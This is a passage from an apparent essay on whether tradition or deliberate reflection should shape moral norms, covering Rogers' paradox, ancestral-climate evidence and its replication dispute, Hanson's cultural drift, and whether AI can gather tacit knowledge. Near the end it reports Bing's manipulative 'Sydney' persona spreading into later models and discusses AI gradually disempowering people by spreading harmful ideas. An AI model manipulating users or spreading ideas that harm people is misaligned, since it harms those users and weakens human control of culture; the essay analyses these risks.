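If the effort of finding the right answer cancels out half its benefit, most people will still follow tradition when the environment changes in three out of ten generations. MacAskill's argument from economic growth therefore needs the further premise that people can now work out their values easily enough to make the effort worthwhile.

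Δ also differs between norms. An economy that doubles every twenty years soon changes which trade a son should learn, but has much less effect on whether people resent being cheated. So a norm against cheating could stay useful through changes that made most career advice worthless.

### Why copying loses value when nobody tests

Suppose that κ is 0.5, Δ is 0.1, so that a shock comes every ten generations on average, and everyone is finding out for themselves. The first person to copy can expect a payoff of 0.9, while everyone else gets 0.5. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers. By the time 89 percent of people copy, the average copier's information is nine generations old. If everyone copied, nobody would notice a shock, and copying would be worth nothing.

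Copying spreads until its payoff falls to 0.5, the payoff everyone would have had if nobody had ever copied. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox, though Deffner and McElreath (2022) say in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* that there is nothing inherently paradoxical about it. Each copier avoids the effort of finding out but leaves fewer people whose answers are worth copying.

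With the same numbers, the average payoff would be highest, at 0.67 instead of 0.5, if only about 60 percent of people copied. But copiers would then do better than people who find out for themselves, so copying would keep spreading. In the model, anyone who tests an old norm helps everyone who later copies them but gets nothing in return. If moral change works at all like this, people left to themselves will test their norms too little. That gives some support to convened reflection, although a society could also make life easier for dissenters.

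A very traditional society is also slow to adjust. Suppose everyone takes the old action and conditions change only once. If 89 percent of people are traditionalists, it takes six generations for more than half of the population to adopt the new action, compared with two generations if 57 percent are. With generations of twenty years, that is 120 years instead of 40.

These results depend on people copying blindly. As *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* recounts, Boyd and Richerson pointed out that Rogers' result holds only if the sole benefit of copying is avoiding the effort of learning. Le describes "critical" learners, who copy first, check whether the copy works, and find out for themselves only if it doesn't. If everyone did this and checking were effortless and reliable, everyone would end up with the right action and lose κ only in the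 5 percent of generations in which conditions had changed. The average payoff would be 0.975, nearly twice what blind copying gives.

In a changing world, the value of a tradition depends heavily on whether the people who follow it can tell when it has stopped working. A farmer whose grandfather's planting date no longer suits the weather will see the crop fail. A daughter exhausted by caring for her parents knows something is wrong, but she can't easily tell whether the norm is out of date or she has been unlucky. The Chicago doctors who hid cancer diagnoses had no way to test their habit.

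### When selection also supplies information

In Rogers' model, new information comes only from people who discover things. Hayek thought selection supplies it too, even if nobody discovers anything. Deffner and McElreath's model, which adds people of different ages, includes something similar. Age differences alone leave Rogers' paradox in place. But if the right behavior also helps people survive, the old are more likely than the young to have it, because many who got it wrong have died.

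In one version, young people who try to find the right behavior succeed half of the time. Those who have it survive each period with probability 0.93, and those who don't with probability 0.85. If conditions stay the same, after twenty periods about 86 percent of the survivors have the right behavior, although none of them has learned anything since youth. Copying these survivors is much more likely to produce the right behavior than trying to find it oneself, and 98 percent of the population become copiers. When the right behavior helps people have more children but not live longer, only 38 percent become copiers.

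A population with this kind of filtering eventually does far better than it would if each member learned only individually, which is close to what Hayek claimed for tradition. But it also takes longer to recover from a shock, because hardly anyone is tracking conditions. A tradition shaped by long selection may therefore work very well in steady conditions but be unusually slow to improve after they change.

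### What the model assumes about moral questions

In the model, anyone who makes the effort κ always learns the right answer. This is a fair simplification for planting dates, but someone can spend ten years on moral philosophy and still be mistaken. Suppose the effort gives the right answer only 70 percent of the time. Before subtracting κ, it is then worth 0.7β − 0.3β, or 0.4β, so 0.4β replaces β in the formula. With κ at 0.2 and Δ at 0.1, the share of traditionalists rises from 56 percent to 89 percent, but what they copy is right only 60 percent of the time, down from 90 percent.

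Burke was therefore right that people who reason badly have reason to rely on tradition. But they should not expect much from a tradition that came from earlier people who reasoned no better. A tradition deserves more trust if selection also shaped it, which is least likely for norms that had little effect on how a group fared.

If people would lose more by finding out which action is right than the β they gain from taking it, nobody finds out. Everyone follows tradition, and after enough shocks the tradition is no better than a coin toss. Some moral questions may be like this, because β counts only the benefit to the person who acts. A farmer in 1750 who worked out that the suffering of pigs mattered might have helped the pigs a great deal but would have gained nothing from it. Everybody in a society may follow tradition on such a question because nobody has had any reason to look into it.

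The model does not apply where nobody can discover a right answer, however hard they try. We can still use it to describe how people divide into those who copy and those who think for themselves, but not to judge which of them are acting well.

### Evidence from seventy generations of climate

If the model is roughly right, people should value tradition less where conditions have been less stable. Giuliano and Nunn tested this with climate, which has the advantage that people had little influence on it before 1900. They used temperatures climatologists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other records going back to the year 500. They averaged the temperatures within each of seventy twenty-year generations and measured how much these averages varied where each population's ancestors had lived.

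Giuliano and Nunn measured attitudes toward tradition with the World Values Survey, in which respondents say how much they resemble a person who thinks it important to follow the customs handed down by their religion or family. They scored the answers from 1 to 6, with 6 for those who value tradition most.

Across 75 countries, people whose ancestors had lived through more climatic instability put less value on tradition. The coefficient is −1.95, so a typical difference in instability between countries, 0.11, corresponds to an answer about 0.2 points lower on a six-point scale. Most countries' averages are fairly close to 4.5, which makes 0.2 points a larger difference than the scale suggests. After controls for income, distance from the equator and historical development, the effect is 36 percent of a standard deviation, a sizable part of the usual difference between countries. Among ethnic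 groups in the same country, the effect is much weaker, at about 0.08 points, or one-twentieth of a standard deviation of individual answers.

They also tested the model's prediction that populations with less stable ancestral climates abandon old practices faster. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a 10-percentage-point gap in women's participation in paid work in 1970 corresponds to a 6.6-point gap in 2012. In the country with the least stable ancestral climate, the same 1970 gap corresponds to no gap in 2012.

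These results fit the model, but they show at most that people's attachment to tradition varies with the stability of their ancestors' climate, not that traditions were useful where people kept them. Neighboring countries also share much of their climate and history, so the 75 countries provide considerably fewer than 75 independent tests.

If the results are correct, they are a problem for premise 4. People seem to have inherited their attitude to tradition along with the traditions. A family whose ancestors lived in a steady climate may still trust inherited customs in a city where jobs, family size and life expectancy have changed within living memory.

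### The dispute over the data

Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) replicated Giuliano and Nunn's *Understanding cultural persistence and change* in an *Economic Inquiry* paper with the same title. They compared the methods Giuliano and Nunn described with what the original computer code did. They examined only the analyses of individuals, so they did not test the result for 75 countries.

In a July 2024 version of the replication, Bertoli and colleagues list 26 discrepancies and could correct 14. For example, the analysis of whether Native Americans speak an Indigenous language at home counted children under five as not speaking one, although the census had not asked about them. After the corrections, 9 of the 17 main estimates could no longer be distinguished from zero. The abstract of their earlier working paper reports a smaller, non-significant effect in almost every case. The published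 abstract more cautiously reports "a more nuanced relationship" between ancestral climate and tradition.

Giuliano and Nunn replied to the working paper in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024). They say their published tables are correct and that most of the supposed errors are disagreements about whom to include. The replicators wanted to exclude people who did not live in an identifiable metropolitan area. Giuliano and Nunn answer that this removes rural America, including most of the Native Americans in the study, and cuts the number of Indigenous groups in the main analysis from 83 to 30. They concede some minor imprecisions and acknowledge that several estimates for Native Americans become much weaker without the rural population.

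The two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. One dispute is over whether to include Americans with ancestors from places such as Puerto Rico and the Philippines, where English is an official language. When either side leaves these groups out, ancestral climate no longer predicts whether Americans of foreign descent in general speak another language at home. But it still predicts how often parents who speak another language pass it on to their children, and the effect is stronger than in the original article. Giuliano and Nunn have a good case for including Puerto Ricans, since about 70 percent of those in their sample speak another language at home. Still, a result that depends this much on who is in the sample is weaker evidence than the original article suggested.

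The evidence therefore gives the model modest support. The link across countries has held up, though it could have other causes, and the link among individuals is uncertain. The model's logic, that an answer that was right for old conditions may be wrong for new ones, doesn't depend on either link.

### Norms that change without selection

In Rogers' model, traditions become outdated because the environment changes while they stay the same. Robin Hanson argues that modern norms are also changing, with too little selection to correct them, a process he calls cultural drift.

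*Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver reacts well enough for its speed and the bends ahead. The paper argues that three hundred years ago, conditions changed slowly and there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. A culture that adopted harmful norms was weakened by war, famine or disease, and its neighbors took its place. Since then, nation-states have merged these cultures into a few hundred, and the world's elites have come to share a single one. Peace and wealth have weakened selection so much that "cultures hardly ever die anymore". The economy now changes conditions quickly, and people most admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last.

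The loss of variety matters because useful changes are rare. Suppose that in each generation one culture in a thousand discovers by chance a better way of organizing family life. Among 100,000 cultures there would be about a hundred discoveries for others to copy, but among 200 cultures the chance of even one would be 18 percent.

Hanson worries about norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as what counts as success or when a decent person marries. He is not worried about technology and business methods, which are improving as fast as ever because one firm can try something new and others can see how it turns out. In *i fear maladaptive culture*, he grants that weak selection would do little harm if such norms stayed the same and suited many conditions. People could not improve on what their ancestors had learned, but they could go on using it. He thinks this is no longer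 possible because the norms keep changing, and he doubts that reason drives most of the changes.

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. The United Nations projects that the world's population will peak in the 2080s and then decline. If women have 1.5 children each, every generation is about 71 percent as large as the one before, and after four generations the population is about a quarter of its original size. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he points out that healthy species don't normally shrink in times of peace and plenty.

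Hanson considers two explanations. One is that old habits now respond to the wrong signals. For example, people used to need children to support them in old age, but now they have pensions. People still seek status, but they now get it through long years of education, which leave less time for a family. The other is that selection has become too weak to correct such mistakes or to stop norms from drifting. He thinks both are true, and estimates that a mistake that once took 50 years to correct now takes about 275. He got that figure by asking five AI language models, so it is no better than a guess.

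Hanson expects selection to eventually resume through differences in birth rates. The population of the Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of modern technology, has been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, it would grow from roughly 400,000 to eight billion in under three centuries. Hanson expects the Amish and groups like them to become dominant after a long decline in the world's population and innovation.

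### Objections to the drift argument

Economic changes may explain falling fertility without drift. A reader of *i fear maladaptive culture* points out that women can now earn as much as men, that children bring in less income than they did on farms, and that far fewer children die. Countries with very different cultures have responded in much the same way, and Japanese couples did not start having fewer children just to copy the West. On this account, people noticed that conditions had changed and adjusted, like the people in Rogers' model who learn for themselves. The result may still be bad for their societies' survival, but falling fertility would then be a poor example of random drift in norms, and Hanson would have much less evidence that other norms drift.

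Hanson probably also overstates how uniform modern culture is. Countries still differ greatly in religion, family law and the treatment of women, even though their elites may read the same newspapers. In some ways, individuals have more room to experiment than peasants did. An unmarried couple who moved in together in an eighteenth-century village would have faced far more pressure from their neighbors than a couple in a modern city.

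In contrasting the present with the past, Hanson also assumes that selection among peasant cultures worked well. One reader objects that his argument relies heavily on group selection, which isn't always strong and failed to remove foot-binding, for example. If selection was often weak before 1700, its decline since then is a smaller loss than Hanson supposes.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, gives reasons to doubt that innovation will collapse. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people have fewer ideas, but the economist Charles Jones, whose paper Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. The essay also quotes Boyd, who thinks universities and laboratories have made innovation less dependent on population size, though he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people.

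*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a more basic difficulty. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection will have done what it is supposed to do. Hanson regards this as a disaster because he values liberal norms and innovation, and he would have to defend those values by ordinary argument. He replies in *Our Big Oops* that people who want their descendants to achieve something need to have descendants. That is true, but it makes survival a means to other ends, and it gives nobody a reason to adopt a norm they think is wrong just because it would spread.

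### What is left for undesigned change to rely on

Even if Hanson is wrong about fertility, weaker selection is a problem for anyone who defends undesigned change on Hayek's grounds. Hayek expected harmful norms to decline along with the groups that held them. If groups now seldom decline, or take centuries to do so, a norm can stay popular for a long time without being tested in this way. This was already true of many norms before AI systems existed, and faster change would make it true of more.

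Hayek could still appeal to imitation, which doesn't require any country to collapse. But if most countries copy the same few models, they will have fewer alternatives to compare.

None of this shows that an assembly would do better. In Rogers' model, when conditions become too unstable for tradition, people learn individually, without coordination. The case for convening an assembly depends on the further point that people test too little when others get most of the benefit. Even then, a society could fund small experiments with different norms and let people compare the results, without asking anyone to agree on a list of values.

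Hanson's own remedies would require a good deal of design. In *Our Big Oops*, he says that splitting the world into many small, inward-looking cultures might help, though this would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* discusses milder ideas, such as subsidies for unusual communities, and finds an obstacle to each. Children raised in such communities tend to join the majority culture unless the community is very closed, and most people dislike very closed communities. Restoring the conditions in which undesigned change used to work would therefore require a plan for all the world's cultures and the power to carry it out. Hanson objects to the long reflection partly because it would need that kind of power.

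A changed environment weakens Hayek's presumption in favor of established rules more for some norms than for others. Promise-keeping depends on facts about people that have changed little in a thousand years, so anyone who wants to abandon it should still have to explain why. The duty to care for aging parents also has a long record, but mostly from a time when families were larger and few people reached ninety. Nursing homes suit the new conditions better in some ways, but they have been common for only a few generations, and nobody yet knows how a society that relies on them will fare. Neither family care nor nursing homes have lasted long enough under present conditions for their survival to count for much, so families and governments have to judge both by how old people and their children are doing.

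## Whether AI can gather the knowledge that planners lacked

To judge how elderly people and their children are doing, a government would need knowledge that is tacit or spread across many people, and according to premise 2 it cannot gather such knowledge. Hayek had in mind a planning board that worked from statistics. An AI system could read letters, watch video and talk with a million families in the same week, so the premise may be false of an assembly that has such a system, even if it is true of Hayek's board.

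The hope that computers could make central planning work is decades old. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the Soviet economy, and the CIA was worried enough to set up a task force. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Soviet leaders balked at the price, more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Glushkov never got to try his plan, so its rejection doesn't show whether it would have worked. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, thinks the plan would have failed and that today's AI would fail too.

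### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge by saying "we can know more than we can tell". He thought people using a skill attend to the whole task and rely on many details without attending to them. In the Cosmos Institute's example, a bank manager listens to a business owner ask for more time to repay a loan, and senses that something is wrong. The man's posture, the rhythm of his speech and the difference from earlier meetings all contribute to a single impression, and she couldn't list what went into it.

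Polanyi thought people could share knowledge they can't put into words if someone gave them the means to show it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he noted that witnesses who can't describe a face can still help the police assemble a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features.

Planners also lacked knowledge that was missing for simpler reasons. The table separates four kinds, with rough judgments of how much AI could collect.

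| What planners lack | Training on text and behavior | Sensors | Interviews by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge nobody has written down, such as which neighbor has a spare room | A little, from messages and purchases | Some | Most of it, if the interviewer asks in time |
| Knowledge its holder can't state, such as how to help a proud father wash | A good deal, given many recorded examples | Useful mainly for making the recordings | Some, by asking for reactions to particular cases |
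| Knowledge people have a reason to hide, such as a daughter's resentment | Some, from what people do | Some, until people learn what the sensors measure | Depends on what people think will happen to their answers |
| Knowledge that exists only once someone faces a choice, such as whether a family will be glad it took a parent in | Guesses based on other families | Nothing before the choice | People's guesses about themselves |

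### What people could say if someone asked

The shipper in Hayek's example could easily tell a planner which steamers will sail half empty, but a planning office would have had to combine his answer with thousands of others into a total. An AI system does not need totals, so it could read a foundry's order for a certain grade of coal, find a wagon and get the coal to the right siding by Friday. This removes one of Hayek's main reasons for leaving the decision to the person on the spot.

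AI can also combine facts that no one person knows. At Gogoll's imaginary insurer, the engineers, actuaries and lawyers each know part of why the company may be charging people by race. A system with access to the code, the pricing rules and the legal advice could combine what they know, though a manager would still have to act on the result. Collecting such data can be expensive. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay thinks AI could probably learn which local facts matter, but that its advocates have to show the knowledge would be worth the expense.

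The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to shift decisions toward the center. They start from the principle that an organization should put knowledge and decisions in the same place. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, summarizes their model, which has a headquarters and a local entrepreneur, such as someone who runs one café in a chain. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. As long as the entrepreneur can't pass on what she knows about her customers, there is a good case for leaving her in control.

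In the model, AI turns what she knows into something that headquarters can own and copy. It also lets headquarters process far more information, which helps most when lessons from one café improve the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions.

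They also warn that centralization can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning her neighborhood's tastes costs the café manager 3 and adds 10 to the café's profit. If she can threaten to leave and take the knowledge with her, she might bargain for half of the gain, which leaves her 2 better off. If the company can copy what she has learned and do without her, she gets nothing for it and loses 3. She will stop learning, and the company's record of the neighborhood's tastes will go out of date. Copying loses value in Rogers' model for a similar reason, because too few people are still finding things out for themselves.

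Goldfarb replies that AI could just as well decentralize. In a franchise, the local routines are often in a manual already, while headquarters has the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, the café owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new ideas. He questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm. His caution is sensible, because a company can tell its branches what to sell, but an assembly has much less control over how families live. Still, the model shows that whether decisions become more or less centralized depends on whose knowledge becomes easier to copy and who can use the copy.

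The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), writing for Project Syndicate, thinks "AI socialism" would be dangerous even if it worked. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and in his view Stalin had enough information to prevent it. Stalin used what he knew to take as much grain as possible. Acemoglu also worries that private companies may centralize information, and favors regulation to keep it dispersed. He describes this as turning Hayek's argument on its head.

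The Cosmos Institute argues mainly against replacing the whole price system, but some of its readers think AI-assisted planning could matter without going that far. One points out that a human body is far more centralized than an ant colony, though neither has a central planner, and that AI could make society more like a body. Another expects governments with better sensors and language models to try much more ambitious planning and do significant damage. On both views, premise 2 could still be true of a complete plan but become a weaker protection against partial ones.

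### Learning what people cannot say

Polanyi wrote that schooling in the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars haven't shown that he was wrong, because their makers trained the software on a great many examples of driving instead of putting the skill into words. So a machine may still be able to acquire knowledge that people can't state, if it has enough examples of what they do.

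The Cosmos Institute accepts this about driving but thinks the bank manager is different, partly because somebody has to decide what goes into the training data. If the bank records the conversation and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake, the system can't learn from handshakes. Any particular set of records has this problem, but a video camera captures posture and pauses even if no one thought they were relevant. People also learn from experience that others have selected for them, as when a bank decides which customers a trainee will meet.

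Another reason is that the manager's reputation depends on the loan, and she has to balance it against her duty to the bank and her relationship with the customer. That helps explain why she pays such close attention, but a system without a reputation might still learn to notice the same things. The essay also says that she takes part in the meeting and can choose each question based on the man's last answer. An AI system that conducts interviews can do this too.

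The essay contrasts AI's success at chess with its failures in games of complicated social reasoning. A reader answers that most predictions over the past ten years that AI would stay bad at something have been wrong. This reader expects skilled manual work to take longest, perhaps ten years or more, because suitable robots don't yet exist. If so, AI may learn to recognize social cues, such as an old man's embarrassment, well before it can do physical care work, such as helping him into the bath.

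### A test of research taste

Researchers need tacit judgment to decide which idea is worth months of work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models have this judgment about AI safety research, which looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals, which ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

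Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give. Afterward, agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences held with strong confidence, but across all preferences it was 49 percent, no better than before. The discussions therefore seem to have increased agreement only where people ended up sure of their view, though some of them were sure beforehand.

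To get a clearer standard, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the others were too close to 50 percent to distinguish from guessing.

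Even 60 percent is not much evidence of judgment. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, and if 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do so about half of the time. However, Fable 5 scored only 48 percent when it was set to reason briefly, and it improved by a similar amount in a harder version of the test, so it probably wasn't just lucky.

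Some of Fable 5's errors had little to do with taste. The models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question.

The human researchers could also discuss the proposals, an advantage the models lacked. A reader of *TASTE* objected to the comparison for this reason. One of the test's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers who have talked. Another reader thought that neither side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent perhaps ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web.

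Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. With only 92 pairs, any one model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably, and it doesn't show that they are incapable of this kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

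How people instruct or train a model can also strongly affect its judgments. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), another test with research proposals, LLaMA-3.3-70B caught only 5 percent of the unsound proposals under standard instructions. More aggressive instructions raised that to 56 percent, but the share of sound proposals it recognized fell from 100 to 74 percent.

Training made an even larger difference in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, by Gong, Li and Zhou (2026). They reduced recent management articles to their research questions and theories, then asked AI models and experienced journal editors and board members which of four tiers of journal had published each one. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Eleven leading models averaged 31 percent, and the majority vote of the editors and board members was right 42 percent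 of the time. A small model they had trained on about 4,500 earlier examples was right 59 percent of the time. Training a model of that size took about an hour on one specialized chip.

The comparison favors the small model, because Gong and colleagues had trained it on exactly what the test measured. The result is still striking, because the editors they tested hardly agreed with one another, yet a machine could learn a pattern from their profession's past decisions. Premise 2 requires knowledge to be hard to extract as well as hard to state, and here it was easy to extract. But the model learned which ideas good journals publish, and those may not be the best ideas. Gong and colleagues themselves treat a journal's rank as a stand-in for what a field values, not for the true quality of the work. Family life also leaves far fewer records than academic publishing, and few families would agree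 to be filmed in private.

### What people have a reason to hide

Soviet factory managers often understated what their plants could produce, because a manager who easily met one year's target could expect a higher one the next year. A faster computer would not have corrected these false figures.

The same problem can arise among three families considering hiring a nurse for their parents at $900 a month. The nurse is worth $500 to the first family, $300 to the second and $200 to the third, or $1,000 in all, so they ought to hire her. If an AI system asks each family what she is worth to them and divides the bill in proportion to the answers, the first family would pay $450 if it answered honestly, but only $400 if it said $400. If the third family also understates her value by $50, the total falls to $850 and nobody hires the nurse. If the families instead split the bill equally, the third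 family would pay $300 for something worth $200 to it, so it has a reason to say that she is worth nothing.

The system could ignore what the families say and estimate the nurse's value to them from their bank statements and how often they call a doctor. That might work once, but when families learn what determines their share of the bill, some will change what they buy or how they pay for it. Economists have designed rules that make it in people's interest to tell the truth in some situations, but those rules work by changing what people gain from lying, and more computing power can't substitute for that.

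People often hide their views on moral norms from their neighbors more than from any planner, and AI interviews could help a lot to reveal those views. Many of the Somali women surveyed in 1980 wanted genital cutting to end but still planned to have their own daughters cut. An AI interviewer could ask every family in a district, in confidence, whether it would give up the custom if a third of the others did, and then publish only the total. If well over a third said yes, those families could safely stop together.

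Nobody would have to decide anything on the families' behalf. But a government could use the same interviews to find out who privately disagrees with it, so people would need good reasons to trust the promise of confidentiality.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. The Cosmos Institute concludes that no survey, however large, could have led Sony to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it was available.

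That is probably right about surveys, but Morita had other evidence. He had seen people carry large stereos to the beach and play music in their cars, and he guessed from this that they would want a Walkman. An AI system might make such guesses too, but neither Morita nor a machine could find out whether the guess was right before people had the chance to buy the product.

The essay also borrows a story from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never thought to act on them. The essay treats this alertness as hard to program. But a system that suggested uses for what was in her kitchen might have saved her four dollars, so the story supports the argument less well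 than the Walkman example.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well models anticipate what people will do next. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models often proposed the same tasks and methods as those communities, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them rated lowest the ones whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so the models had probably not found good ideas that everyone else had missed.

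AI could still make trials less expensive. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay observes that large firms often employ people who later leave to found successful competitors, and that AI might help those firms judge their employees' ideas. Planning would then replace some trial and error, but the firms would still need customers who were free to reject their products.

### From what people approve of to what they would come to value

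The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom the Cosmos Institute quotes, thinks a single AI system could hold the knowledge and preferences of a great many people, perhaps of everyone, which no person or group could do. This seems to be what Hayek said an assembly on values could never have. But a model of what people prefer now may be a poor guide to what they would prefer after living differently.

A model trained on the conduct of the Chicago doctors of 1961 would have correctly predicted that most of them preferred to hide a cancer diagnosis, and it might have learned how they did so tactfully. It could not have learned from their conduct how patients would take the truth, since patients so rarely heard it. Writings by lawyers and philosophers might have given the model good arguments for telling patients. It would then have been helping people reason about the norm, which is different from collecting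 the knowledge contained in it.

Evidence from people who already live differently helps, but those people are seldom typical. Suppose that in a town of 100 families, 20 have taken a parent in, and 16 of those 20 are glad they did. These families probably had a spare room and a parent who was easy to live with, so a model that applied their 80 percent rate to the other families would probably overestimate how many would be glad. If only 30 percent of the other 80 would be glad, a rule requiring every family to take a parent in would leave 40 of the 100 glad. A more detailed model could account for the size of the house and past quarrels, but not for what a mother and her son-in-law will discover about each other only when they live together.

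Even if an AI system correctly predicted how people's values would change, people would still have to decide which values were better. For example, families who take their parents in might come to see this as what love requires and look back on nursing homes with horror, while families who use nursing homes might come to prize the independence of both generations and look back on the old duty as servitude. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay says the key problem in AI is choosing what to optimize for, and thinks it gets harder as the group gets larger. Undesigned change doesn't solve this problem either, because families will choose differently and the outlook that ends up more common need not be the better one.

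### How much of premise 2 is left

An assembly on the care of aging parents could use good AI tools to learn which families are coping, who lives near whom, and what nurses have noticed but never reported. Premise 2 is no longer a good reason to think the assembly can't learn such facts. The premise is also getting weaker for skills that people can't describe, at least when those skills leave plenty of records, though *TASTE* gives some reason to expect uneven progress.

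The assembly would have more trouble finding out which daughters resent the work if their answers affected who had to pay for it. It could not find out how people would feel about a way of sharing the work that no family had tried. The first gap comes from people's incentives and the second from timing, so a more capable model would narrow these gaps less than the others.

Hayek's case for leaving people free to act on what they know therefore survives, but it now rests less on the difficulty of sending knowledge to a center. It rests more on the need for people to keep producing new knowledge by trying things, and on Acemoglu's point that a center that knows a lot can do a lot of harm. An assembly could respect both concerns by publishing what it learned and letting families decide what to do about it.

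## Whether undesigned change still serves people when AI takes part in culture

Many families deciding how to care for an aging parent now ask an AI system for advice. Until recently they could ask only other people, who would grow old under much the same norms. The defense of undesigned change assumes that only people invent norms, choose between them and pass them on, so a norm has to suit people well enough for them to keep choosing it and passing it on.

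### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has stayed roughly in line with human interests because ideas needed people to carry them. Recipes and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but a community ruined by an idea could no longer pass it on, which limited the harm. The paper makes a similar argument about states, which needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and partly for that reason educated their citizens and gave them votes.

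This protection was never strong, as Kulveit and colleagues accept. Foot-binding survived because it crippled girls without destroying the communities that practiced it.

AI could weaken even this protection by taking over each of the roles people have played. It already writes songs and essays, recommends what people watch, and talks to them as a friend or tutor. Ideas might then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to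 keep it out, so people still did some of the selecting in this case.

Kulveit's later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), gives an example of an idea that ruined the people who held it. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people, the Xhosa, killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy now. Kulveit compares such ideas to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. But a virus that lives mainly in another species can keep killing people indefinitely, because it doesn't depend on them to spread.

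Suppose, using invented numbers, that an idea ruins each believer within a year, and that each believer persuades half a person on average before then. A thousand believers would be followed by 500, then 250, until the idea died out. If AI systems also persuaded 10,000 new people every year, whatever happened to earlier believers, the number of believers would settle at 20,000. The idea would then ruin that many people each year for as long as the systems kept spreading it.

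The Xhosa case fits this argument less well than it seems to. Most of the Xhosa survived, and one reader of the essay notes that there are more than nine million today. The belief probably died because the ancestors did not rise, and survivors can see that a prophecy has failed no matter where they heard it. Another reader points out that ideas that don't need people would be indifferent to them rather than hostile.

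In the comments on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a reader quotes a reply from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that people will still choose which culture to consume. Because they have strong instincts against dying and, he expects, will own great wealth, a culture that harmed them would lose customers. Someone answers that money doesn't protect people from bad ideas, because culture influences what they spend it on. Davidson's argument seems right about ideas that would quickly kill their followers, but it is less convincing about the ones Kulveit thinks more likely, which would persuade people to put their money and effort into spreading them.

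### Variation, transmission and selection

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) are less pessimistic. They ask how AI affects the variety of ideas, how people pass them on, and which ones spread.

AI can add variety to a culture, as it did in the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it calculated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Researchers later used a stronger program to evaluate the decisions of professional players, and found that they had improved very little between 1950 and 2016, then suddenly got much better. The players copied AlphaGo, but they also invented moves that neither it nor earlier players had used. They could soon tell which new moves were good because a game of Go has a winner, but someone who tries an unusual way of caring for a parent has no such result to judge it by.

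Chatbots can preserve knowledge that would otherwise go unread, and people have used them to help revive dying languages. But they represent communities badly when there is little text from them, so frequent AI editing could make those communities' writing less distinctive. This is a particular problem for moral habits, because much of what people know about them is never written down. A boy who learns about tact from a chatbot, for example, will miss what he would have picked up by watching his grandmother.

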